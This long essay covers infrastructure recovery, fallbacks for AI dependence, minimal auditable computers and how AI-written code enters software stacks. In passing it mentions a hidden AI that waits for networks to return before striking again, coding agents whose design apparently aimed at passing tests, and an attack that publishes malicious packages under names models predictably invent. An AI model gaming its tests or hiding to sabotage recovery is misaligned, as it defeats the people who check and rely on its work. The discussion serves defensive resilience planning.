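The NotPetya malware reached the Danish shipping company Maersk on 27 June 2017 through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program. Maersk had backups of many individual servers, but not of its domain controllers, the servers that hold the list of users and control what each may do. Its roughly 150 domain controllers constantly copied one another, which would have protected the company if a few had failed, but NotPetya wiped nearly all of them.

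According to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in *Wired*, one Maersk controller in Ghana survived because a power cut had already taken it offline. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, so an employee flew to Nigeria with a disk and handed it to a colleague, who took it to the recovery centre in England. Maersk could then rebuild its other systems on top of the restored controllers.

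Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, although Greenberg reports that some staff worked on the recovery for close to two months. In the meantime, employees who knew the business did most of the computers' work by hand, taking bookings through WhatsApp and personal email accounts. Snabe said that shipping volume fell by only 20%. If the fall lasted ten days, the loss was 200 percent-days, or two days of normal volume, far less than the damage to the computers would suggest.

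On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again each time they started, before they could download the correction. Technicians had to start them in a limited mode and delete a file by hand. For computers with encrypted disks, they first needed a 48-digit recovery key, and some organisations had stored their keys on servers that had also crashed.

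Keys were therefore recovered first, then the servers that other machines relied on, then office PCs. Delta Air Lines' crew-scheduling software could not catch up with the backlog even after the machines were running again, and the airline cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. A backup computer with the same security software would have crashed like the original, and even independently written programs sometimes share faults.

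Electricity grids have the same difficulty on a larger scale, because most power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. Grid operators rely on a few "black-start" plants that need no outside power. Typically a small diesel generator or battery opens the gates of a hydroelectric station, which then sends power to a larger station. Operators reconnect customers in small blocks, because adding too much demand at once could stop the generators. They restore several separate sections of the grid this way, then match their frequencies and join them.

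Mainland Spain and Portugal had to restart their grids after losing power at 12:33 Spanish time on 28 April 2025. According to ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, Spain received power from France at 12:44 and from Morocco at 13:04, and started several of its own hydroelectric plants. Portugal's only land neighbour, Spain, had also lost power. Portugal's two black-start plants began working at 16:11 and 17:26, after earlier attempts had failed. Portugal had restored its transmission grid by 00:22 the next day, and Spain by about 04:00, all in Spanish time.

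In a worldwide shutdown, survivors would not get the early help from abroad that Spain had, so their situation would be closer to Portugal's that afternoon. A community could prepare by writing its own restart order on paper, listing everything each step needs. For example, the pump controller may need a password stored on a server that needs the office network. If any step depends on a later one, somebody must break the circle in advance, perhaps by putting a printed password in a safe. The bootstrap from hex0 to GCC solves the same problem for compilers.

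### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

A restart plan can be correct when somebody writes it and useless ten years later. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, examines this problem in British finance, where about three quarters of firms were using AI by November 2024. He divides their AI dependencies into three classes:

- **Substitutable:** the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort.
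- **Degradable:** the firm could continue at a reduced level, with staff or simple rules doing the work.
- **Irreducible:** the service would stop without the AI.

A bank that uses a chatbot for customer questions has a degradable dependency if it keeps enough trained staff to answer the phones. Suppose 100 people once answered 10,000 calls a day and the bank now employs 20. If the chatbot fails, those 20 can handle only 2,000 calls, or 20% of normal service. If the bank dismisses them too, the dependency becomes irreducible, even if the bank still officially plans for staff to take over.

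Shelby writes that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". The manual process needs staff who can still do the work without the AI and who practise often enough to keep the process usable. If a company has let the old process die, he calls the fallback "fictional". His examples are invented and he did not test the framework on a real firm, but his argument rests mainly on how skills and staffing work. Machines meant for emergencies can fail too, as the Portuguese plants did when they first tried to start.

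The effect of testing depends on how quickly faults build up. Suppose that an unused fallback develops hidden faults that stop it from working at a rate of 10% a year, and that each test finds any fault, which is then repaired. If the fallback works, the loss from the outage is 400 percent-days, as in the earlier example. If it doesn't, the loss is 1,000.

| Testing | Chance that the fallback works | Expected loss (percent-days) |
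|---|---|---|
| Every month | 99.6% | 402 |
| Every year | 95% | 429 |
| Every three years | 86% | 482 |
| None for ten years | 37% | 779 |

Most of the benefit comes from doing any testing. North American grid rules require each black-start plant to be tested at least every three years, which would be reasonable at this invented rate of decay but too seldom at a much higher one. People probably forget procedures faster than machines develop faults, and staff who leave take their knowledge with them, so people should practice more often than machines are tested.

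Drills also reduce service. A full-scale drill that cut service to 20% for one day each year would lose 80 percent-days of service a year, or 1,600 over 20 years. If only one real ten-day outage occurred in that time, the drills would have saved about 350 percent-days. Drilling a different tenth of the organisation each year would reduce the 20-year loss to 160 and give everyone practice within ten years, although a full switchover might still reveal problems that no partial drill could.

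Some companies that run large computer systems go further and cause small failures on purpose, even at busy times. Woods explains that they expect surprises however carefully they plan, and use these failures to learn which skills and tools help. Afterwards they review what happened without blaming anyone. A hospital would have to be more cautious, but it could switch off its AI scheduling tool for an hour in one clinic.

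Staff also need to know when to start the fallback. A crash is obvious, but Shelby warns that an AI model can keep answering on time while its answers get worse, for instance because its supplier has changed it or the firm now serves a different kind of customer. He recommends testing the model on cases with known answers and deciding beforehand how many errors count as a failure. Without such a limit, a company could fail to use even a well-rehearsed fallback.

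### Proposals for services that work without AI

An AI service can disappear quickly. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Full access returned on 1 July. One of the models had been on public sale for only three days, and users could switch to other models, so the interruption is weak evidence of what would happen if a model disappeared after years of heavy use.

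Perez wants the law to prepare for such interruptions and for AI systems that nobody can stop. His study of 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm found no stop in about 80% of them. The share may be lower for AI in general, because the incidents come from a public database and people are less likely to report a problem that somebody stopped in time. Where the harm was physical or the system was an agent, the missing element was usually the technical means to stop the system.

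He proposes several safeguards:

1. Equipment controlled by an AI agent should have a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use without a password or technical knowledge.
2. Hospitals, banks and utilities should have a duty to keep a minimum service going during an interruption, such as sorting patients by urgency, authorising payments or supplying water. Each sector would set its own level.
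3. Institutions should keep offline copies of essential records and test whether they can restore them.
4. Certain actions by agents, such as payments or deletions, should take effect only after a delay in which a person can intervene.

People don't always use a manual control when it is needed. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Perez also notes that anyone can press the button for no reason and injure people by stopping the escalator suddenly. Employees at a water plant would need to practise using a manual valve and know that they are allowed to use it.

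Dubber and Lazar make similar proposals for infrastructure that a military AI might attack. They would divide control networks into separate sections, so that an intruder in the water system could not reach the power system, and keep controls that staff can operate on site. They also want paper copies of critical records and manual ways to send signals, but not a general return to manual work. They think operators have neglected these familiar precautions because of cost and overconfidence in keeping attackers out.

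Perez says that neither existing continuity rules nor AI laws require institutions to keep essential services running during an AI-related interruption. He cites American continuity rules, though, and Shelby's account suggests that British finance is an exception. British regulators already require financial firms to identify their important services, set a maximum tolerable disruption for each, and stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios. AI counts as one of the resources behind a service, so a bank has to plan for losing it. The European Union has had comparable rules for financial firms since January 2025. Hospitals and water companies would need their own rules, and a bank's "plausible" scenarios are unlikely to include a month without any networks.

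### When somebody attacks the fallback

Most of this research assumes that failures are accidents, which do not adapt to people's preparations. NotPetya was a deliberate attack, but Dubber and Lazar point out that it contained no adaptive logic either. Once it had spread, nobody was trying to stop Maersk from rebuilding.

The inspection routine that catches the most accidental faults can be the worst one against an attacker who knows it. Suppose that a fallback's weak points are its power supply and its stored software, that nine in ten accidental faults affect the power supply, and that a technician has time to check only one of the two each month. Always checking the power supply would miss 10% of accidental faults, and an adversary who knew the routine would always succeed by tampering with the software. Tossing a coin each month would give the technician an even chance of catching the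 adversary, but would miss half of the accidental faults.

Drills are also weaker evidence when there is an attacker. A machine with a dormant hardware trojan could pass every drill, and someone watching could learn which machine starts first. The components needed first in a restart, such as black-start plants and stored keys, are also the most useful to sabotage. The loss formula has a related weakness, because an attacker who waits for the networks to come back, like the hidden AI that Gruetzemacher describes, can start the outage again.

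In December 2015, hackers attacked Ukraine's electricity companies, opening circuit breakers remotely and cutting off about 225,000 customers. To hinder recovery, they also erased operators' computers, damaged the devices that relayed commands to substations, switched off backup power in control rooms and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the outage. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. Remote control took much longer to restore.

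The hackers had months to study the companies' networks, but they could not reach switches that worked only by hand. To defeat manual controls, an attacker would have to send people to the substations or trick the crews, which is harder to do in a hundred places at once.

Woods's emphasis on adapting to surprise suits deliberate attacks better than does planning based on how often past accidents happened. He cites Meir Finkel's study of how armies recovered from an enemy's new weapons and tactics. An attacker can study a written plan and prepare for it, but has a harder time preparing for a response the crew has not thought of yet. Maersk's employees, for example, took bookings by WhatsApp without a plan that an attacker could have found beforehand.

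## What is given up for simplicity

People can improvise with a computer only if they understand it, and nobody understands all of a modern one. Designers have built complete systems that one person can read, but these do far less than a laptop with a web browser. How much that matters depends on which jobs people still have to do and what equipment survives.

### Counting the lines

In 1985 Niklaus Wirth and Jürg Gutknecht, computer scientists at ETH Zurich, spent a sabbatical in California working on some of the most advanced workstations available. The software kept failing, and Wirth and Gutknecht often could not understand its designers' explanations of how it worked. Between 1986 and 1989 they wrote their own system. *Project Oberon* (Wirth and Gutknecht, 2013) explains the whole system in one book, including its windows, text editor, network, mail server, drawing program and compiler.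 For the 2013 edition Wirth also designed a processor and put it on an FPGA board with 1 MB of memory, which easily held the whole system. The compiler has fewer than 2,900 lines, and the system recompiles itself in under ten seconds.

On a programmers' mailing list, Onyschuk (2014) put the whole Oberon system at under 10,000 lines, excluding the description of the processor. He was replying to someone who had counted 342,686 lines in MINIX 3, another fairly small operating system. The MINIX count included comments and blank lines, and Onyschuk added that Oberon programmers fit more into a line than C programmers do.

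A later American project tried to include more of what people expect from a personal computer. Viewpoints Research Institute's *STEPS Toward The Reinvention of Programming* (2007) set a goal of using 1,000 to 10,000 times less code than usual. Amelang, Freudenberg and colleagues (2011), in *STEPS Toward Expressive Programming Systems*, gave themselves a limit of 20,000 lines. By then their system could handle documents, email, spreadsheets and presentations, and they used it to write the report. They kept the code short by inventing a small language for each kind of job. One of these languages produced all the graphics in 457 lines.

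The team counted every line it wrote, including code that only made the system faster. But in 2011 the system still relied on temporary supports, including a C compiler that the team admitted was large. The team also replaced the web with a simpler one of its own design, so ordinary web pages would presumably need to be converted.

Some of the reductions in code size also depend on which program is used for comparison. The team implemented TCP/IP, the rules computers use to exchange data over the Internet, in about 160 lines, compared with some 20,000 for a typical version in C. In *A survey of small TCP/IP implementations*, Sitaker (2009) thought the code looked longer than the team claimed. He also mentioned a 2001 program that reportedly fitted TCP/IP and a web server into about 400 lines of C. Compared with that program, the team's code is shorter by a factor of about 2.5, rather than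 about 125.

For *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, the blogger sk ran four line-counting tools on the same test version of the kernel in June 2026. One counted every line of every file and gave 43.2 million. Two that recognise programming languages agreed on about 42.6 million, of which roughly 32.4 million were code. The fourth counted two million fewer because it skipped the files that describe circuit boards. Open Hub, a website that measures open-source projects, counts 36.5 million lines of code in Chromium, the basis of Google Chrome, and 32.7 million in Firefox.

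| System | Lines of code | Left out of the count | What users can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Oberon | Under 10,000 | The processor's description | Write, draw, program, and exchange files and mail with other Oberon machines |
| STEPS in 2011 | Under 20,000 | The C compiler and temporary supports | The above, plus spreadsheets, presentations and a separate web |
| Linux kernel 7.2 | About 32.4 million | Firmware, compiler and desktop | Run other programs on a vast range of hardware |
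| Chromium | 36.5 million | Operating system and compiler | Open nearly any web page, video or online service |

The kernel and browser together are about 6,900 times the size of Oberon. A kernel built for a known computer needs only some of the code, so the difference is smaller on any one machine. A kernel that needed 5% of it would still have 1.6 million lines.

Transistor counts differ even more. A Z80 has about 8,500, while Apple's M1 laptop chip has 16 billion. But much of a modern chip is memory that repeats the same small pattern, so the M1 is not two million times harder to understand.

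### Where the bulk comes from

More than half of the Linux code is drivers, as Leemhuis reported in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*. The driver for AMD's graphics chips alone has about 6.35 million lines, more than 600 times as many as the whole Oberon system. Much of that driver is automatically generated lists of the chips' internal settings. Project Oberon avoids nearly all of this driver code by supporting only a handful of devices.

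Browsers grow because nobody can make website owners rebuild their old sites. A browser has to display pages from the 1990s as well as this year's, and run the programs that come with them. It also needs a decoder for every common image, video, sound and font format. Open Hub's count includes nearly four million lines of HTML, the language of web pages, and many of these probably belong to test pages that developers use to check that old features still work.

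Each decoder also processes files from strangers, so its bugs can be dangerous. In 2025 Debian's package tracker listed four unfixed security problems in its version of Chromium. One was in the media code and could let a malicious page corrupt the browser's memory. Such problems need continual fixing, and a community without an internet connection would be left with the version it had.

Rewriting a program does not remove its old obligations. The Linux kernel grew by about 563,000 lines between version 7.1 and the first test version of 7.2, even though developers were also deleting support for processors from the 1980s.

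### What a community would miss

Most urgent jobs after a disaster need little computing. A year's accounts for 500 households, each making five trades or deliveries a week, would fill 6.5 MB at 50 characters an entry. A 500-character message takes about half a second to send over a slow serial line of 9,600 bits a second. A 1,000-page medical manual without pictures needs about 2 MB. Starting a pump when a tank runs low takes a few lines of code.

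Survival computing would not need streaming video, 3D games, advertising or shared online documents. But a nurse trying to identify a rash or someone choosing wild mushrooms would want photographs, so the archive needs at least one simple image format.

The browser is hard to give up because hospitals and utilities often use their own internal software through it. A clinic with only simple computers could lose access to patient records on its own local server. Old records may also be in formats such as PDF or Excel that a small system can't read. Staff could export the essential records as plain text now, while they still have modern PCs that can do it in minutes. The exports would lose the layout and formulas, and staff would have to repeat them regularly.

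### Connecting to a pump

Surviving machinery is the hardest case because the community doesn't choose how the machines communicate. Water plants use programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that read sensors and switch motors. Many of them support Modbus, a simple protocol from 1979. A computer can change a setting in a Modbus controller by sending eight bytes that contain the controller's number, the command, a location in the controller's memory, the new value and an error check. A programmer could add this to Oberon, which already supports a serial port, but would still need a list showing which memory location starts the pump. That list may exist only in the supplier's software.

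Profibus, another common factory protocol, is more difficult. It can run at 12 million bits a second and requires replies within strict time limits, so manufacturers normally use a dedicated chip. An FPGA is fast enough, but somebody would have to design the circuit and test it on real equipment. Some newer controllers accept commands only over encrypted connections, which could be impossible to open without the supplier's credentials.

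A big operating system doesn't guarantee a connection to factory equipment either. Linux long had a driver for one company's Profibus cards. Developers ported it from an older version of Unix in 1998, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026). Wuollet, in *Protocols*, an old post on an automation forum, asked whether anybody knew how to use it. The driver had a fatal bug from at least April 2005 to October 2008, and the person who fixed it knew nobody who could test the repair. In May 2026 a developer proposed deleting the driver because it seemed to have no users, and noted that the company's later cards officially support only Windows. Bergmann (2026), a kernel maintainer, agreed, adding that anyone still using it could add it back on their own machine. Linux had already been due to drop a newer, more general set of factory-network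 code, which had received only 11 changes in three years, according to Phoronix's *Linux 6.13 To Drop Fieldbus Just Five Years After Being Merged*.

A water company has a few ways around this. It can store an old version of Linux with the card it supports, if someone has tested them together on the actual plant. It can also keep the supplier's Windows PC offline as a translator, which takes a plain request such as "pump 2 on" from the simple computer and passes it to the controller. Nobody can audit the PC, but the simple computer can check the PC's actions by reading the water level from a separate sensor.

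The company can also bypass the controller. Many industrial sensors, regardless of manufacturer, send a measurement as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. In a tank five metres deep, 4 milliamps would mean empty, 12 would mean 2.5 metres and 20 would mean full. A cheap circuit can read this current, and a relay can operate the switch that starts the motor.

Bypassing the controller also removes its safety rules, which may stop the pump when the pipe runs dry or prevent chlorine from being added when no water is flowing. Engineers would have to find every rule and rebuild the important ones, which is much safer to do before an emergency. Where they can't, operating valves by hand is probably better than using a small computer programmed with only part of the process.

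### Where to stop

People who worry about complexity disagree about how much to leave out. Machdyne would stop at technology that has proved useful. A system that rarely changes is easier to learn, check and repair, and its owner doesn't have to keep up with the market. But manufacturers can still stop making its parts. Wirth and Gutknecht wrote their first compiler for a processor that later went off sale, and Wirth had to write a new compiler and design a new processor to keep the system running. The FPGA he chose is also made in modern factories. Astrobe's *Project Oberon FPGA RISC5 Workstation* offers a free copy for a newer board, so volunteers have had to move the system again.

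Permacomputing favors small systems for reasons of ecology and craft. Manufacturing accounts for most of the carbon emissions of a typical phone or laptop, so software that runs well on old machines avoids the emissions of making new ones as well as saving electricity. Supporters also value tools that one person can build and repair. One example is Uxn, a virtual computer designed by Hundred Rabbits, two artists who live on a sailboat and grew tired of software that needed a fast connection and a new laptop. Uxn has 32 basic instructions and 64 KB of memory. A programmer can write the core of an emulator for it in a few hundred lines of C, and people have written text editors, drawing programs and music software that run on any machine with an emulator.

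Uxn programs should outlive the computers they were written on, much like documents stored with a one-page description of their decoder. But the emulator normally runs on Linux, Windows or macOS, so its user still depends on that operating system and the hardware beneath it. The standard version also has no network device and cannot protect the rest of its memory from a faulty program. The movement's motives also limit what gets built, because someone who enjoys making a music program for its own sake has little reason to write a driver for Profibus, a network that connects factory equipment.

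Others would keep ordinary systems and make them easier to understand. In *Gliver completes the Guix desktop*, Lemmer-Webber (2026) praises Gliver, a program that arranges windows on a Linux screen. Users can look up what any key does, jump to the code behind it and change that code while it is running. She was not a programmer until she began customising a text editor that worked the same way. This approach could enable many more people to repair software while keeping their browsers and drivers. However, Gliver relies on the Linux kernel and on separate programs for drawing, fonts and the display. Users can learn a great deal about their desktop, but these lower layers remain far too large to check. Gliver is also unfinished. Lemmer-Webber has to type a command to create a new workspace, and she doubts that the program suits people who don't know its programming language.

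The remaining option is to keep modern computers and stockpile spares. Ten used laptops would probably cost less than ten Machdyne computers, and they could open old files, display photographs and run the supplier's pump software. Kevin Boone has asked why survivors would bother with a Z80 if a PC survived. Stockpiling laptops is probably the best plan for a power cut or the bankruptcy of an online service. It is weakest against an intelligent adversary, since every laptop could share a hidden flaw that nobody can find. Some laptops may also not work without an account on a distant server, so the owners should test them offline for several months.

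### Is a small system safer?

Wirth argued in 2013 that the complexity of popular operating systems gives outsiders places to hide back doors, and that the only safe remedy is to build a new system from scratch. Simple arithmetic partly supports him. At a hypothetical rate of one serious mistake per 1,000 lines of code, Oberon would contain about ten mistakes, and the kernel and browser together would contain about 69,000.

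That assumes code quality is the same everywhere. *Quantitative Analysis of Faults and Failures in a Complex Software System* (Fenton and Ohlsson, 2000) studied telephone-switching software and did not find that large modules had more faults per line than small ones. This suggests that the gain comes from having less code in total, not from splitting a big program into small pieces. It also matters which code is left out. *An Empirical Study of Operating Systems Errors* (Chou, Yang and colleagues, 2001) ran automatic checks on Linux and OpenBSD and found error rates in drivers up to three to seven times higher than in the rest of the kernel. A system with few drivers therefore avoids some of the worst code, although the checks detected only certain kinds of mistake and both studies are old.

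People can also read a small system, but they can miss bugs even in short code. Lemmer-Webber describes an experiment by Ka-Ping Yee and David Wagner, who hid three bugs in about 100 lines of Yee's voting-machine software. They told four experienced security reviewers where to look, but not how many bugs there were. One reviewer found two bugs in about 70 minutes. The other three needed between two and four hours to find the easiest, and nobody found the hardest in about 20 hours of combined work. One reviewer later told Lemmer-Webber that they all thought the bugs were obvious once they had seen the answers.

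At five lines an hour, reading Oberon would take 2,000 hours, or about one working year. The Linux kernel and Chromium together would take about 6,900 working years. A community could read all of Oberon but not the other two, and its reader might still miss a well-hidden flaw.

More reviewers would help, but small systems rarely have them. Only one of the four reviewers found the medium bug. If each new reviewer had an independent 25% chance of finding such a bug, a project would need 11 for a 95% chance that at least one succeeded. The Linux Foundation's *Browser Engines* lists 12,916 contributors to Chromium from 301 organisations. They don't all check each other's work, but millions of users also report strange behaviour, as Andres Freund did with XZ Utils. Although the Profibus driver was small and public, a fatal bug in it lasted more than three years because hardly anyone ran the driver.

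Obscurity offers some protection from ordinary criminals, who prefer targets with millions of users, but it would offer little from a capable AI, which could read all 10,000 lines of code in minutes and look for a flaw that the community had missed. Some simple systems also lack useful defences. Oberon, for example, keeps all its programs in one shared memory, though its compiler adds checks that stop a program from reading past the end of a list. A small system is safer for its owner if somebody reads its code thoroughly, connects it to very little and keeps protections like these checks.

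### A second computer

Owners of a simple computer can keep their modern one too. In 2023 Machdyne recommended its machines for tasks like writing a book or learning something new, but probably not for paying taxes or browsing the web. Someone who used a simple computer every day would also notice its faults and remember how it works, which often doesn't happen with a backup that sits unused.

Machdyne says Zeitlos now has a text editor, a spreadsheet, a calendar, printing without extra drivers and backups of every version of a file to a USB stick. The computer also has programming lessons and three languages. Its built-in web browser and messaging programs let it go online when its owner chooses, but each connection exposes it to strangers' files.

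Price is a larger obstacle. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the owner will ever need the machine in an emergency. If they bought the cheapest model, at €279.95, purely as insurance, it would have to be worth about €9,300 in that emergency to break even. If they would pay €230 just to have a quiet place to write, only €50 of the price is insurance, and the machine has to be worth about €1,700. Daily usefulness is therefore a stronger reason to buy it than a frightening forecast.

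Computers for a class of 25 would cost about €7,000 at the current price. At €50 each they would cost €1,250, which a school might spend on a programming course anyway. Machdyne makes too few machines to reach that price soon, so a cheaper board with a well-documented chip, or an old PC running the same small system in an emulator, may spread the skills faster. The emulator would teach people the system but would not give them hardware they could trust.

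Files must also move easily between simple computers and ordinary ones. People would soon stop using a writing machine if they had to retype their work to send it to a publisher, or a spreadsheet that their accountant couldn't open. Plain text and simple tables are enough for most of these exchanges. A water company could start with its daily logbook, recording tank levels on the small computer and sending a copy to the office each evening. Once a month, the operators could use the same computer to run one pump.

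## How AI-made code and designs get into the stack

Operators could read every line of a small computer's software without learning that an AI had written some of it. Machdyne, which set out to build computers that could outlast a hostile AI, now relies on AI to develop them, and its founder has been unusually open about this.

### The founder's account

In February 2025, Machdyne's founder acknowledged only occasional help from AI. In *Compromised*, dated 25 July 2026, the founder described a much deeper dependence: "I am fully compromised. I have merged with AI." After decades of working alone, the founder had a backlog of unfinished projects, which AI was now completing one by one under the founder's "vague supervision". The founder could not imagine going back to working without it.

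The founder had trusted in a "human in the loop", a person who reviews and approves the AI's work. By July 2026 this no longer seemed enough, because "AI is already in the human". AI had a part in almost every plan the founder had made for resisting it, and the founder worried about no longer being an effective advocate for humanity. Machdyne has since linked the post to a sequel, *Decisions*.

The company's next announcement, *Machdyne 3.0*, is undated but probably came after 8 August 2026, because Machdyne's *Blog Entries* did not list it on that date. In it, Machdyne credited AI with speeding up its operating system, Zeitlos, until it offered a useful graphical environment. The company plans to sell complete computers with Zeitlos installed and to keep "riding the wave". Owners of these machines can load new circuits as well as new programs, so AI-assisted changes could reach the processor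 too. In *Staking a Claim*, the company had promised to pick a period of technology and build a wall around it.

The founder gave no example of AI steering a design in a harmful direction, so "compromised" seems to mean dependent. Zeitlos is also open source, so buyers can inspect it. But neither post identifies the parts that AI wrote, and the phrase "vague supervision" suggests that the founder didn't read them closely.

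### Where it enters

Even a developer who never uses AI can end up with AI-written code, because most small projects take code from upstream, meaning the larger projects they build on. In June 2025 Sasha Levin, a Linux kernel maintainer, disclosed that an AI model had written an entire patch in Linux 6.15, including its description. Levin had reviewed and tested the patch, but the other reviewers did not know that an AI had written it. Machdyne's small servers run a version of Linux, so a patch like this could reach their owners without anyone at Machdyne using AI.

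AI-made code also gets in through dependencies, the libraries that a program needs. In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a widely used Python library that guesses how a text file encodes its characters, released a complete rewrite made with Anthropic's model Claude. A program that always installs the newest version would have switched to the new code automatically.

AI is also used to design chips. The American start-up Verkor reported in 2026 that its agents had turned a 219-word specification into a finished layout for a simple RISC-V processor in 12 hours. They used a research design kit that no factory supports, so nobody could order the chip. Commercial layout tools began using machine learning before chatbots became popular, and Synopsys launched one in 2020. An owner who avoids all AI-written software may therefore still have a processor that AI helped to lay out.

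Documentation gets less attention than code, although people follow it when they set up a secure system. Machdyne's guide to building a private network includes a table of security benefits that Machdyne credits to ChatGPT. According to the table, using two servers instead of one limits the damage from a break-in. The guide's settings give the servers addresses but include no firewall rules, so the owner would have to write the rules needed to contain a break-in. One of the guide's first commands also fails because it tries to display a file named after a setting instead of writing the setting to a file. A person could easily have made either mistake, but a reader who trusted the tidy table might not notice them.

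The developer's own judgement is the hardest route to inspect. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to learn an unfamiliar Python library. The half who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who let it do the work. The experiment was short and is weak evidence about an expert like Machdyne's founder. But it suggests that people who supervise AI code may understand it less well than people who write their own, which matters because the owners of a survival computer need to understand it.

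### How much code AI writes

Estimates of the share of AI-written code vary widely because researchers and companies count different things.

Daniotti and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to tell human code from AI code. They trained it on functions (short, named pieces of a program) that people had written and on new versions of the same functions written by AI models. They then ran it on millions of changes on GitHub. Companies usually publish internal counts instead. In 2024 Google's engineers explained that they divided the number of characters programmers accepted from AI suggestions by the total number accepted or typed, leaving out pasted text. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counted work carrying the label that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, adds by default.

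| Who counted | Result | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|
| Daniotti and colleagues | About 30% of new Python functions by American GitHub users at the end of 2024 | Other languages, private code and everything since |
| Google | More than a quarter of its new code in October 2024, and about half in early 2026 | Outsiders cannot check it, and the method may have changed |
| SemiAnalysis | About 4% of public changes on GitHub in February 2026 | Other AI tools, and users who remove the label |

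All these figures are for new code, while a stack consists mostly of old code. If a million-line project replaces 5% of its lines each year and AI writes half of the replacements, then AI writes 25,000 lines a year, which comes to about 5% of the project after two years. A survival computer built from mature software may therefore contain much less AI code than these figures suggest, although one bad line in the kernel or compiler could still do serious harm.

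Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, expects the volume of machine-written code to overwhelm manual review soon. Anthropic has responded with a tool that uses AI to look for flaws and suggest fixes for people to check. People then depend on AI both to write the code and to point out which parts to check.

### A compiler written by agents

In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, asked 16 Claude agents to write a C compiler from scratch. His *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that they produced about 100,000 lines of Rust, using nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 of computing. The compiler could build Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. According to *Evaluating Claude’s C Compiler Against GCC* (2026), the work took two weeks, the agents had no Internet access, and the compiler depended only on Rust's standard library. However,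 the model's training data very probably included the source code of existing compilers.

Carlini did not write the compiler, but he designed the conditions in which the agents worked. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude’s C Compiler*, a satirical review, describes the human role as prompting the agents, keeping them running and setting up a very thorough set of tests. Small test programs were easy to divide among 16 agents, but the Linux kernel was one huge job on which they all kept meeting the same bug. Carlini used GCC to split it up:

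1. GCC compiled a random selection of the kernel's files, and the new compiler handled the rest.
2. If the finished kernel worked, the agents concluded that the new compiler had handled its files correctly.
3. If the kernel failed, they gave some of those files back to GCC and tried again, until they had narrowed down the fault.

The compiler passed 99% of GCC's "torture tests", a collection of difficult programs meant to expose compiler mistakes, but Carlini listed several limitations. It couldn't produce small enough code for the 16-bit stage in which an x86 PC begins to start Linux, so it used GCC for that part. Its assembler and its linker, which joins separately compiled files into one program, were still unreliable, and he used GCC's for his demonstration. Even with every optimisation switched on, the programs it compiled ran more slowly than GCC's did with none. New features often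 broke old ones, and Carlini thought the project had nearly reached the limit of the model's ability.

Independent tests also found mixed results. *CCC vs GCC* tested the compiler on Linux and on SQLite, a widely used database program. A summary of the results, *Source* (2026), reports that the compiler processed every C file in the kernel, but the output files contained incorrect linking information and would not link together. This is compatible with Carlini's success if the testers used the new compiler's own assembler, which writes that information. SQLite gave correct answers but ran between 737 and 158,000 times slower than when compiled with GCC. The summary attributes this to the compiler moving values to memory when it could keep them in the processor's fast registers, though that alone probably can't explain the largest slowdown. In dinesh-gdk's *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*,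 a smaller test program gave correct results and ran only 2.76 times slower than GCC's optimised version.

Chris Lattner, who created the Clang compiler, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026) in *22nd February 2026*. Lattner compared it to a competent textbook compiler, but thought some of its design choices were aimed at passing the tests rather than solving the general problem. In a discussion on Brian Lovin's site, a former Google engineer who spent nearly a decade getting Clang to build Linux wrote that starting Linux is one milestone, but that whether the compiled code is correct remains unsettled even for established compilers.

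This was February's model, and later ones may do better. The gap between the cost of writing code and the cost of reading it is a more lasting problem. The agents wrote the compiler for about 20 cents a line. A person reading its 100,000 lines at five lines an hour would need 20,000 hours, or ten working years. At $50 an hour, that would cost a million dollars, 50 times what the compiler cost to write. Tests are much cheaper, but they cover only the programs somebody thought to try. Thompson's backdoored compiler would have passed the torture tests too, because it misbehaved only when it compiled the login program or itself.

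The new compiler would also be of little use for rebuilding because it is written in Rust. A community would first need a working Rust compiler, which comes much later than TinyCC or GCC in the chain that starts from hex0. Agents could presumably write a much shorter compiler in simple C, but Carlini did not ask for that.

### Mistakes, attacks and sabotage

The evidence that AI code can do harm is strongest for ordinary mistakes. In 2025 Veracode, which sells security testing and so profits from concern about the subject, gave 80 coding tasks to more than 100 models. It found a serious, well-known kind of security flaw in 45% of the results. It had chosen tasks where such a flaw was possible, so the figure doesn't mean that 45% of all AI code is unsafe. Newer and larger models wrote more programs that worked, but the programs were hardly more secure. People also write insecure code, and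 the study has no comparable human score to tell which is worse.

For survival computing, mistakes matter most where nobody will see their effects for years. Slow logins led to the discovery of the XZ backdoor within weeks, but a wrong instruction in a program for restoring backups might go unnoticed until an emergency.

Attackers can also use AI tools to reach people who never meant to run their code. One method exploits models' tendency to recommend software packages that do not exist. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) examined 576,000 code samples from 16 models and found that nearly 20% of the recommended packages did not exist. When the researchers repeated a sample of the prompts ten times each, 43% of the invented names came up every time. An attacker could therefore predict a name, publish a harmful package under it and wait for someone to install it.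 Open models invented names about four times as often as commercial ones, which matters to anyone who wants a model that runs offline.

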